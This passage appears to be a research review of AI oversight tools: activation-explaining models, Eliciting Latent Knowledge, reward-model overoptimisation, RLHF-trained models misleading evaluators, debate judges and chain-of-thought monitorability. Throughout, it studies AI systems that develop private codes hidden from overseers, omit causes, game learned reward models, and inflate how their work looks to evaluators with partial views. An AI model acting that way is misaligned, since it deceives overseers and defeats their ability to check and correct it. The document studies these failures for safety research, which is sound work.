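Denamganaï ran a similar test on the pair that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, after predicting that rewording would do substantial damage. Qwen itself reworded explanations from 60 conversations. The test scored damage on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is as bad as substituting the explanation of another activation. The median rewording scored 0.02, while shuffling the words of an explanation scored 0.15. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares is mostly about word order. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English too,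 so shuffling may do some of its damage simply by removing that meaning. About 5% of the rewordings scored above 0.25, even though a judge model had approved them as equivalent, and a person could not tell from the text which ones would do this.

Dingeto found much stronger conventions in a small artificial setting. The target models read stories or marketplace scenes that Dingeto made from fill-in-the-blank templates, so every true detail was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false details that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a detail that appeared in the text only after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation could not have contained it.

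To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's explanations. Changing a coded detail noticeably damaged reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in 8% to 23% with the independent one. True details mattered about as much with both. This test is more direct than paraphrasing because the new reconstructor could not have learned the pair's code. However, the template may exaggerate the problem. It forces the verbalizer to fill every blank, including those it has no information for, which the pair can then use as signals.

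### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning, an explanation can reconstruct an activation well yet be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld argue this using an invented explanation, which claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, which *identifies* the state, but an overseer wants the kind of information in the second, which *characterises* it.

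If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it will not change the score. If it does add something, the score reflects how far its wording moves the reconstructed activation towards the real one. A false characterisation, such as the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would score just as well if its wording moved the reconstruction by the same amount in the same direction.

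Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong account of those features would probably have predicted the wrong answer.

One could object that Anthropic's researchers changed a model's behaviour by editing explanations, for instance from "rewarded" to "penalized". Šekrst and Geld answer that the edited word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the evidence about what this activation does came from watching the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, but it also means that the reconstructor makes the missing behavioural test easier to run. In the version Šekrst and Geld propose,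 an auditor edits the characterising part of a claim and marks the claim as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction changes, the auditor applies the edit to the target model, as Anthropic's researchers did, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

They also recommend reporting the two parts in separate fields and stating how often the verbalizer's checkable claims are false. They would treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about processing. This last step is doubtful, because claims about processing are not necessarily false more often just because they are harder to check.

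Their most serious worry is that users may not always be able to follow Anthropic's advice to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. For strategic deception or a hidden objective in a production model, there may be no other means. Their argument shows that a good reconstruction score gives no reason to believe characterising claims, though it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

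### Choosing between a true account and a close false one

Denamganaï measured how much the explanations help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. The experiments used the released pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 and 93 real chatbot conversations respectively. For each conversation, the verbalizer explained one activation from the end of the assistant's reply. A separate copy of Qwen read the conversation and wrote short true accounts of its topic, its genre, the user's actions and the assistant's actions.

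Each true account then went into two kinds of lineup:

- In an *identification* lineup, the alternatives are accounts of other conversations, so the reader only has to find the right conversation.
- In a *discrimination* lineup, the alternatives are copies of the true account with one or two claims changed. If the conversation is about a "reality-shifting" adventure, a false account may call it "time-traveling".

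Denamganaï aimed for eight alternatives per lineup, though many discrimination lineups ended up with fewer. The score is the share of alternatives that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. But a reader may do better than guessing without any evidence, because edited sentences can sound edited. Denamganaï therefore gave each reader the same lineups with an explanation from another conversation. The resulting score is the *shuffled-evidence floor*, and the reported gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score:

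gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that judged Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 in the discrimination lineups, where the floor was 0.563. It therefore gained 0.052 of a possible 0.437, or 12%. This judge names one account per lineup, so if every lineup had held eight alternatives to the true account, it would have picked the true one about 32% of the time with the right explanation, 22% with the wrong one and 11% by guessing.

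The table shows gains for Qwen. The last column uses a paraphrase of the true account, which removes any advantage from recognising the original wording.

| Reader | Evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | Explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen pair's reconstructor | Explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma pair's reconstructor | Explanation | 63.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
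| Linear probe | Activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| Language model judge | Transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |

To act as readers, the reconstructors convert the explanation and each account into activations and compare them. The linear probe, a simple decoder, predicts a numerical summary of the transcript from the activation. These readers closed 58% to 74% of the distance to a perfect score when finding the right conversation, but at most 18% when rejecting false accounts of it. After rewording, the reconstructors and the probe no longer had a significant gain. The judge did better with Gemma's explanations, gaining about 25% in either wording, but this was far less than it gained from the transcript.

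A reader can thus learn from an explanation roughly what a conversation was about, but little about whether a specific claim about it is true. Šekrst and Geld accepted that reconstruction can support claims that identify a state, but these results suggest that it supports only the coarse ones. Some of the missing detail may never have reached the activation, since the probe also recovered little of it. The model may not need to encode exactly what the user asked for in a single activation at the end of a reply. The lineups also test specific claims from one token, whereas Anthropic advises reading for recurring themes.

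The comparison also favors the transcript a little unfairly. Denamganaï proves that when the transcript determines whether an account is true, an activation cannot contain more information about that than the transcript, and an explanation cannot contain more than the activation. The transcript was therefore bound to be the best evidence, and a model reading it had already filtered out the false accounts that the model could not reject. The gains measured for the explanations could also be too high, because the baseline uses explanations of the wrong conversation, which may mislead a reader and lower the baseline score.

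Other ways of turning activations into text did not close the gap. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave the judge a 19% gain on Gemma when asked simply to describe the text. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would produce if it were the network's last layer, gave at most 7%.

Denamganaï suspects that the training objective is the cause, because it doesn't require an explanation to rule anything out. Two explanations that differ in one claim are also nearly the same string, so the reconstructor is likely to turn them into nearly the same activation. Denamganaï presents this as a conjecture and thinks its strongest version, that almost every optimal pair would fail to discriminate, is probably false.

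No people read the explanations in this study, because human readers could not cover so many lineups. Denamganaï used the judge and the other readers instead. As a check, Denamganaï planted a made-up word in both the explanation and the true account, and the judge almost always chose the true account. This shows that the judge uses the explanation, but a person might draw different conclusions from the same text.

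The lineups also test for private conventions in another way. If a pair had one, its own reconstructor should gain more from its explanations than a reconstructor from another model family. For Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did at least as well as Qwen's own. For Gemma's, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's, which suggests a shared convention. But when the true accounts were reworded, Qwen's did better by 18 points, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. Both pairs discriminated poorly, so private conventions cannot be the main reason for the poor discrimination.

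### Did the hint cause the answer?

A transcript can show what a user asked, but often not why the model answered as it did. Denamganaï found a case where an experiment could establish the reason. Both target models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to one option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused its answer. In control prompts, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model already gave without one. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it points to, so only the run without the hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

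Readers had to choose between two accounts, one in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it made no difference. A reader who knew the right option could often guess which account was correct, because hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while most control hints pointed to the right one. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on cases where every hint was wrong.

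Neither model's explanations helped much, and no reader gained more than 8% from them. None of the 465 explanations of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. Yet the activations contained relevant information. Linear probes trained to detect it scored 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance.

A probe has an easier task than a verbalizer because its training examples specify what to detect. A verbalizer has to select what to mention, and it gets little reward for mentioning a fact that accounts for little of an activation's variance. The researcher also read the activations at only one point, just before the answer, chosen because Qwen's probe worked best there. In a smaller check at the end of the hint, the explanations did echo the hint's content, but they did so whether or not the hint later changed the answer.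 The experiment therefore shows that a verbalizer can omit a cause that is present in the activation. It also partly addresses Šekrst and Geld's worry, since rerunning a model without a suspected cause can supply the ground truth for at least some claims about processing.

### Training the target model instead of the reader

In July 2026, before the lineup experiments, Dingeto proposed changing the target model so that its activations are easier to check. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. Each tries to read a chosen fact from an activation, and the target model learns to make this possible:

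loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

The weight w sets how much the second task matters. The model and the predictors could develop a private convention, so Dingeto tested the result with new probes that were not used in the training.

With RECAP, new probes could read all the chosen facts in the artificial stories and scenes, and new verbalizers stated them correctly nearly every time. The private codes disappeared, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information).

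The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The chosen facts were whether particular words had recently appeared. For 64 words, new probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and any increase in prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, prediction error rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Of the words a new verbalizer stated, 44% were correct, up from 6%, but the reconstructor still relied on many false ones. Making a fact easy to read from an activation did not ensure that the verbalizer would report it.

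For this reason Dingeto recommends checking explanations with a probe instead of trusting the text. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with the false one that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This avoided about 87% of the drop that a false word normally causes. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from false ones with a score of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model was at chance. But the protection covered only the words chosen for it. On other words, the RECAP model's probe did slightly worse than the ordinary model's (0.66 against 0.70).

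Developers would have to train a model with RECAP and keep using it in any later training, because the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of training without the predictors. A fact that can be read from the activations may also have no effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's output barely changed. The predictors also need correct labels to learn from. A program can label which words occur in a text, but nobody has such labels for whether a model intends to deceive.

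Denamganaï suggests changing the verbalizer's training instead, by adding a reward for explanations that help a reader tell true accounts from close false ones. This would target the failure the lineups revealed, but nobody has reported trying it. It too requires accounts already known to be true or false, which are easy to write about a transcript but much harder to obtain for a model's plans.

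## Models of human judgement in oversight

Developers use models that stand in for people to train and evaluate AI systems, as well as to explain them. In training and evaluation, the model learns to predict people's ratings, and its predictions then serve as the training signal or the evaluation result. However, the ratings it learns from cover only what people can judge.

### The diamond and the camera

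The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary vault whose defences an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge some of the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for plans whose videos people would like.

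Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some may leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. For the predictor to predict that video correctly, its internal computation must account for what happens to the camera. ARC therefore wants to train a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor, which uses that computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

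The natural approach is to train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would answer the simple cases correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The *human-simulating reporter* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

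| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human-simulating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Theft that the camera misses | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only the first two rows, because nobody watching the video could label the third correctly. In those two rows a person's belief is true, so both reporters have the same training error. If people occasionally mislabel a case, the human-simulating reporter fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

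The warm start of a natural language autoencoder has the same weakness. A verbalizer can fit the summaries perfectly by always reporting what a reader would infer from the text, regardless of what the target model has computed.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

ARC evaluates remedies by looking for any conceivable case in which they fail, so a counterexample shows that a remedy could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that works on present systems might stop working on more capable ones with little warning.

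One remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observers. A person operates the vault, tries to mislead other people who are watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera. If the operator uses flaw 9 and the observers consider only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observers will be wrong. A reporter that imitates them will then contradict the operator's correct label and do badly in training.

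The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. Its answers match every label the operator can supply, but they are wrong when a plan depends on physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but ARC argues that a predictor may acquire some knowledge far more easily than any assistant could learn to explain it.

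Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. The human-simulating reporter needs an entire model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty favours the translator only if its definitions are simpler than the model of human reasoning, which has a fixed size, and the definitions can get longer as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, the definition of "the diamond is in the room" might be more complicated than a model of a person. A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness, though in that case ARC could not rule out that well-chosen training data would make it work.

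In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to ideas that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, though none was a full solution. The most common winning suggestion was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The direct translator's answers should be more useful because they distinguish a real diamond from a misleading picture of one. ARC replied that the reporter could instead pass information through its choice of phrasing, or through its answers to questions that people cannot check. This would be a private convention like those that can develop between a verbalizer and a reconstructor.

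Experiments have been more encouraging than the worst-case analysis. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the models' activations still usually recovered the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew every answer. They could not have calculated these percentages for questions whose answers nobody knows.

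### Reward models as learned judges

The vault's imitation of human judgement is a *reward model*, and such models are in wide use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains to get high scores from it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models that summarize posts from the website Reddit. The probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is

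p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. A difference of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring summary.

This reward model was an excellent proxy for human judgement when measured by agreement rate. On summaries of news articles, which it had not trained on, the larger version agreed with the hired labelers 66.5% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But the model was also biased towards longer summaries, which these rates don't show. When somebody had improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the improved version in 76.4% of cases, while the reward model preferred it in only 62.6%.

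The researchers then trained several summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, allowing some to move further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared the results with reference summaries. They preferred the lightly optimised summaries to those of the starting model, but their approval fell with further optimisation, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Because people judged the summaries, this is direct evidence that optimising against a proxy can lower human approval.

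An agreement rate describes only the outputs in the test set, while optimisation searches for whatever outputs score highest. This search favours outputs that the reward model overrates, which would happen to some extent even if the model's errors were random. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem as a change of distribution. The reward model learned from the original language model's outputs, but it has to score outputs that change as the language model is trained. They repeatedly retrain the reward model on the same human comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble current outputs. This made the reward model more accurate and improved the final language model.

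### How far optimisation can go

Measuring how approval rises and then falls over the full course of optimisation would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against a proxy.

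The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the original model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of this distance, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 148. For the best of 60,000, it falls back to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

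Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much optimisation a given amount of human data can support. In their theoretical model, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL distance and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the possible gain is at most roughly

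σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

Once K exceeds log(pM), the data no longer support further optimisation. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. With p equal to 1 and K large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 40%. In experiments over that range, the best achievable score followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

In these studies, the "gold" score also comes from a proxy for human judgement. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters and left testing against human preferences to future work. The curves therefore show how a small model of human judgement departs from a larger one. If both overrate long answers, for instance, optimisation can exploit that bias without lowering the gold score.

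Recent work also identifies errors that optimisation exploits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *CriticHack* (2026) examines Robometer, a model that judges from images whether a robot has succeeded. Robometer was good at telling success from failure overall, but much worse when the robot acted on the wrong object. Optimising against it could increase both successes and wrong-object failures, so a rising success rate did not show that Robometer was reliable.

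### When approval rises and accuracy does not

When human approval falls, developers can at least see that something has gone wrong. But if people and the reward model make the same mistakes, approval can keep rising while the answers get no better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading comprehension and programming tasks where they could check the answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

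For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers chose it because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and the correct answers. The proxy therefore matched human judgement more closely than the correct answers did, as a good model of fallible judges should.

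After training, human approval of model outputs rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across three experiments, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the reading task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

These results are disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive exists whenever evaluators make predictable mistakes, but given this critique, the size of the original effects is poor evidence of how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

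### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also be wrong because they haven't seen everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's ratings as if they applied to what the assistant did, so it rewards the assistant for how good the work looks, given what the evaluator believes after reading the log.

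Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same log, this can go wrong in two ways. If the learned behaviour is best by the evaluator's impression but not in fact, then compared with the truly best behaviour it must show at least one of the following:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the work by more, and the work looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the work by less, but the work itself is worse. A student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next step, is overjustifying.

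A model of the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes correct the error. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator rates three kinds of log.

| Log | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that confirm success | The installation succeeded | 10 |
| An error message | The installation failed, and the assistant reported it | 2 |
| No message | 60% chance of success, 40% chance of an unreported failure | 6 |

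Suppose that an unreported failure produced the log with no message. Standard RLHF assigns the rating of 6 to that failure, and concludes that the evaluator prefers unreported failures to reported ones. But the evaluator was rating a gamble. If H is the value the evaluator places on an unreported failure, then

6 = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × H

so H is 0. The evaluator actually prefers a reported failure, which is worth 2. The ratings haven't changed, but a correct model of what the evaluator saw and believed has reversed the inferred preference.

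The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions about how likely the evaluator thought success was after seeing no message.

| Assumed belief in success | Inferred value of an unreported failure | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard RLHF) | 6 | Unreported failure |
| 20% | 5 | Unreported failure |
| 50% | 2 | Neither |
| 60% (correct) | 0 | Reported failure |
| 80% | −10 | Reported failure |

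A model that overstates the evaluator's suspicion brings back the original mistake, while one that understates it exaggerates the evaluator's dislike of unreported failures. Small errors are less serious. At 55%, the inferred value is 1.1 and the preference is still correct. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided that correct beliefs would have determined those values.

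Ratings often would not determine the value of each outcome. If the evaluator had never seen test results, the value S of a success would be unknown, as would the value H of an unreported failure, and the rating of 6 would give only one equation, 0.6 × S + 0.4 × H = 6. Values of 10 for S and 0 for H satisfy it, but so do 4 and 9, which would make an unreported failure better than a success. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*, and no amount of further feedback on the same kinds of log removes it.

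The paper tested the correction in four small simulations. Standard RLHF didn't learn the best behaviour in any of them, while the version with the correct belief model learned it in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. A formula stood in for the human evaluator in every simulation, so the results show what a perfect belief model could achieve, but not that anyone can build one for a real person.

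### Modelling beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people reading a log think in terms of a few features rather than working out a probability for every possible sequence of events. To model a rating, it multiplies how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present by how much the evaluator values that feature, then adds the results. The paper cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew about this mistaken belief could attribute the evaluators' praise to the grasp they thought they saw.

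In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four code samples, and the relevant features are vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator believes that none of the samples has a vulnerability, the ratings are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them.

Adding a sample whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice solves the problem. For instance, if the ratings imply that valid code is worth 5, and valid code with a noticed vulnerability gets −3, the vulnerability must be worth −8. The evaluator still misses the other vulnerability, but this does no harm as long as the belief model records that they missed it. In principle, then, the method doesn't need perfect evaluators, only some cases in which they recognise each feature that matters and an accurate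 account of when they don't.

That account is hard to get because nobody has a list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact one can. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that human concepts are weighted sums of that model's features. The broader model may leave more ambiguity than the exact one, and the proposal is theoretical and has not been tested against human evaluators. It also requires that people's beliefs, including mistaken ones, be recoverable from the AI model's features, which is a stronger requirement than having features for the same concepts.

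### Language models as judges of debates

Another way to address evaluators' limits is to help them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers want to know whether debate would help human judges, but they often test it with a language model as the judge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested both language models and people as judges of debates about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the models' accuracy from 48% to 76% and people's from 60% to 88%. Both gained 28 points, so on this task the model judges' results were a good guide to how much debate would help people, though they underestimated how often people would be right. Equal average gains don't show that the same arguments persuaded both.

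*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered many more tasks than Khan and colleagues did, including mathematics, coding and logic, but used only language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong. They also did better with debate than without assistance when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, the comparison with unassisted answers was mixed. Khan and colleagues' results with human judges support only the part of this study that resembles theirs. A person might still benefit from a debate about mathematics that doesn't help a model judge, because the model may already be able to do the mathematics or may fail to follow the argument for reasons that don't apply to people.

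In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model judges more like particular people. They had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19, and gave language models personas with similar views. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, models with personas 78.5% and models without them 59.8%. They see the high score as a sign that models with personas could help supervise AI systems. However, a proxy for human judges should match their accuracy, so exceeding it is also an error. The models scored about 10 points below the human judges without personas and about 8 points above them with personas.

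### Rating whether a person could follow the reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble if it is intelligible. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate two properties of a chain of thought. *Legibility* is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The leading models they tested scored highly on both.

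Emmons and colleagues checked the rater by artificially damaging chains of thought and confirming that the scores fell. This shows that the rater responds to damage, but not that its scores match what human readers can follow. A capable model may understand abbreviations, skipped steps or mixed languages that most people could not follow, and so rate the text as more legible than it is. Coverage scores have the same weakness, because a rater that can solve the problem itself may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap. The scores are probably most reliable for comparing versions of one model with the same rater. This is close to the use that Emmons and colleagues propose, which is to help developers track how their design decisions affect monitorability. To interpret a score as the share of reasoning that people can follow, researchers would have to give people some of the same texts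 and test what they understood.

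## How a proxy's errors reach the conclusion

Until researchers run such tests, they can calculate how much a proxy's errors could affect a conclusion about people. The derivations below come from basic probability, not published work, except where the text names a source.

### From an agreement rate to a person's accuracy

Suppose a proxy and a person answer the same questions and give the same answer at a rate *a*. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Their accuracies can differ only because of the questions on which they disagree, so

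|person's accuracy − proxy's accuracy| ≤ 1 − a

In the driving game, Andreas and colleagues reported an agreement rate of 0.77, and their model human identified the speaker's state from translated messages with an accuracy of 0.57. A real person's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0.34, if the person were wrong in every disagreement, to 0.80, if the person were right in every one. Guessing gives 0.50, and the model human scored 0.77 on messages that people wrote. So the agreement rate can't distinguish translations that mislead people badly from ones that work as well as human messages.

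A single estimate requires an assumption about where the disagreements fall. If they are equally common on the questions the proxy gets right and the ones it gets wrong, and there are only two possible answers, the person's accuracy is

0.77 × 0.57 + 0.23 × 0.43 = 0.54

The assumption is convenient but not especially plausible. A proxy may well disagree with people mostly on messages it misreads, in which case people would score higher than 0.57. The calculation also assumes that the agreement rate of 0.77 applies to translated messages, which may use words in unusual ways. If agreement on those messages were only 0.60, the range would widen to 0.17 to 0.97.

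Comparisons between two methods are even less secure, because the proxy can overrate one and underrate the other. The difference between their scores can shift by up to 2(1 − a), or 0.46 in the driving game. Belief matching beat direct translation there by 12 points, 0.57 to 0.45, but for people the difference could range from a 34-point disadvantage to a 58-point advantage. The agreement rate would have to exceed 0.94 to guarantee that belief matching is also better for people.

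This is a worst case. If disagreements are independent of correctness and equally common for both methods, every difference shrinks by the same factor, 2a − 1, so the 12 points become about 6.5 and the ranking stays the same. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that judge other systems. A judge that is equally accurate on both systems only rescales the difference between them, but one that is more accurate on one system's outputs can distort the comparison. There is some reason to expect unequal accuracy in the driving game, because direct translation tends to choose the phrases people use most, while belief matching may choose rarer ones, for which the listener model had fewer training examples.

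### From a wrong belief to a wrong choice

The bound of √(2D) on the reward lost in translation assumes that people form the beliefs the proxy assigns to them. It is easy to extend the bound to a proxy that is somewhat wrong. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the belief that the proxy predicts and the belief that a person actually forms. The translation score already limits the average distance between the agent's belief and the predicted one to √(D/2). Distances of this kind add up at worst, so the agent's belief and the person's are on average at most √(D/2) + ε apart. The loss is at most twice this distance:

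loss ≤ √(2D) + 2ε

The original bound's other assumptions still apply.

The bound needs the extra 2ε because a proxy's error can cause a loss almost that large. Suppose an agent's message gives the dark chip a probability of 0.60, and the proxy predicts that a person who hears "blue" will also give it 0.60. The translation score is then zero, and so is the original bound on the loss. If people who hear "blue" in fact give the dark chip a probability of 0.49, they will click on the light chip and be right 40% of the time instead of 60%. The error ε is 0.11, so the new bound is 0.22, and the actual loss is 0.20.

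An error in the predicted belief can also change which translation the method selects. In the next example, an agent's message is about whether a car is approaching an intersection, inside it or past it. The last column gives the KL divergence from the belief the message induces.

| | Approaching | Inside | Past | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Word A, as people understand it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
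| Word B, as people understand it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Word A, as the proxy misestimates it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

The method would choose word A with a correct model of people, but the misestimate makes it choose word B, even though the proxy's estimate for word B is accurate. A person who hears word A will guess that the car is approaching and be right 60% of the time. Word B leaves the person undecided between approaching and inside, and a random guess between the two is right only 45% of the time.

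The misestimate in the table moves 0.2 of the probability from "approaching" to "past", but moving 0.06 would have been enough to flip the translation. Errors of that size are common when data are scarce. Suppose people say word A in 50% of the situations where the car is approaching, 30% of those where it is inside and 20% of those where it is past. A researcher with ten transcripts of each situation might easily find the word in three, three and four of them respectively, which produces the same wrong belief as in the table. With 1,000 transcripts of each, the standard error of the 50% rate falls from 16 percentage points to 1.6.

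### When the explainer and the reader make the same mistakes

The explainer and the reader are often related models, so they may misuse a word in the same way. The proxy's errors would then depend on how the explanation was produced, unlike the errors discussed so far.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 explanations use a word in a sense that people don't share. People answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time when they read an ordinary explanation and 50% of the time when they read an odd one, so they score 82% overall. A simulated reader that shares the explainer's odd senses scores 90% on everything. The overstatement is the share of odd explanations multiplied by the reader's advantage on them:

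0.20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.08

A new set of explanations from the same explainer would give the same result, because the odd senses would recur.

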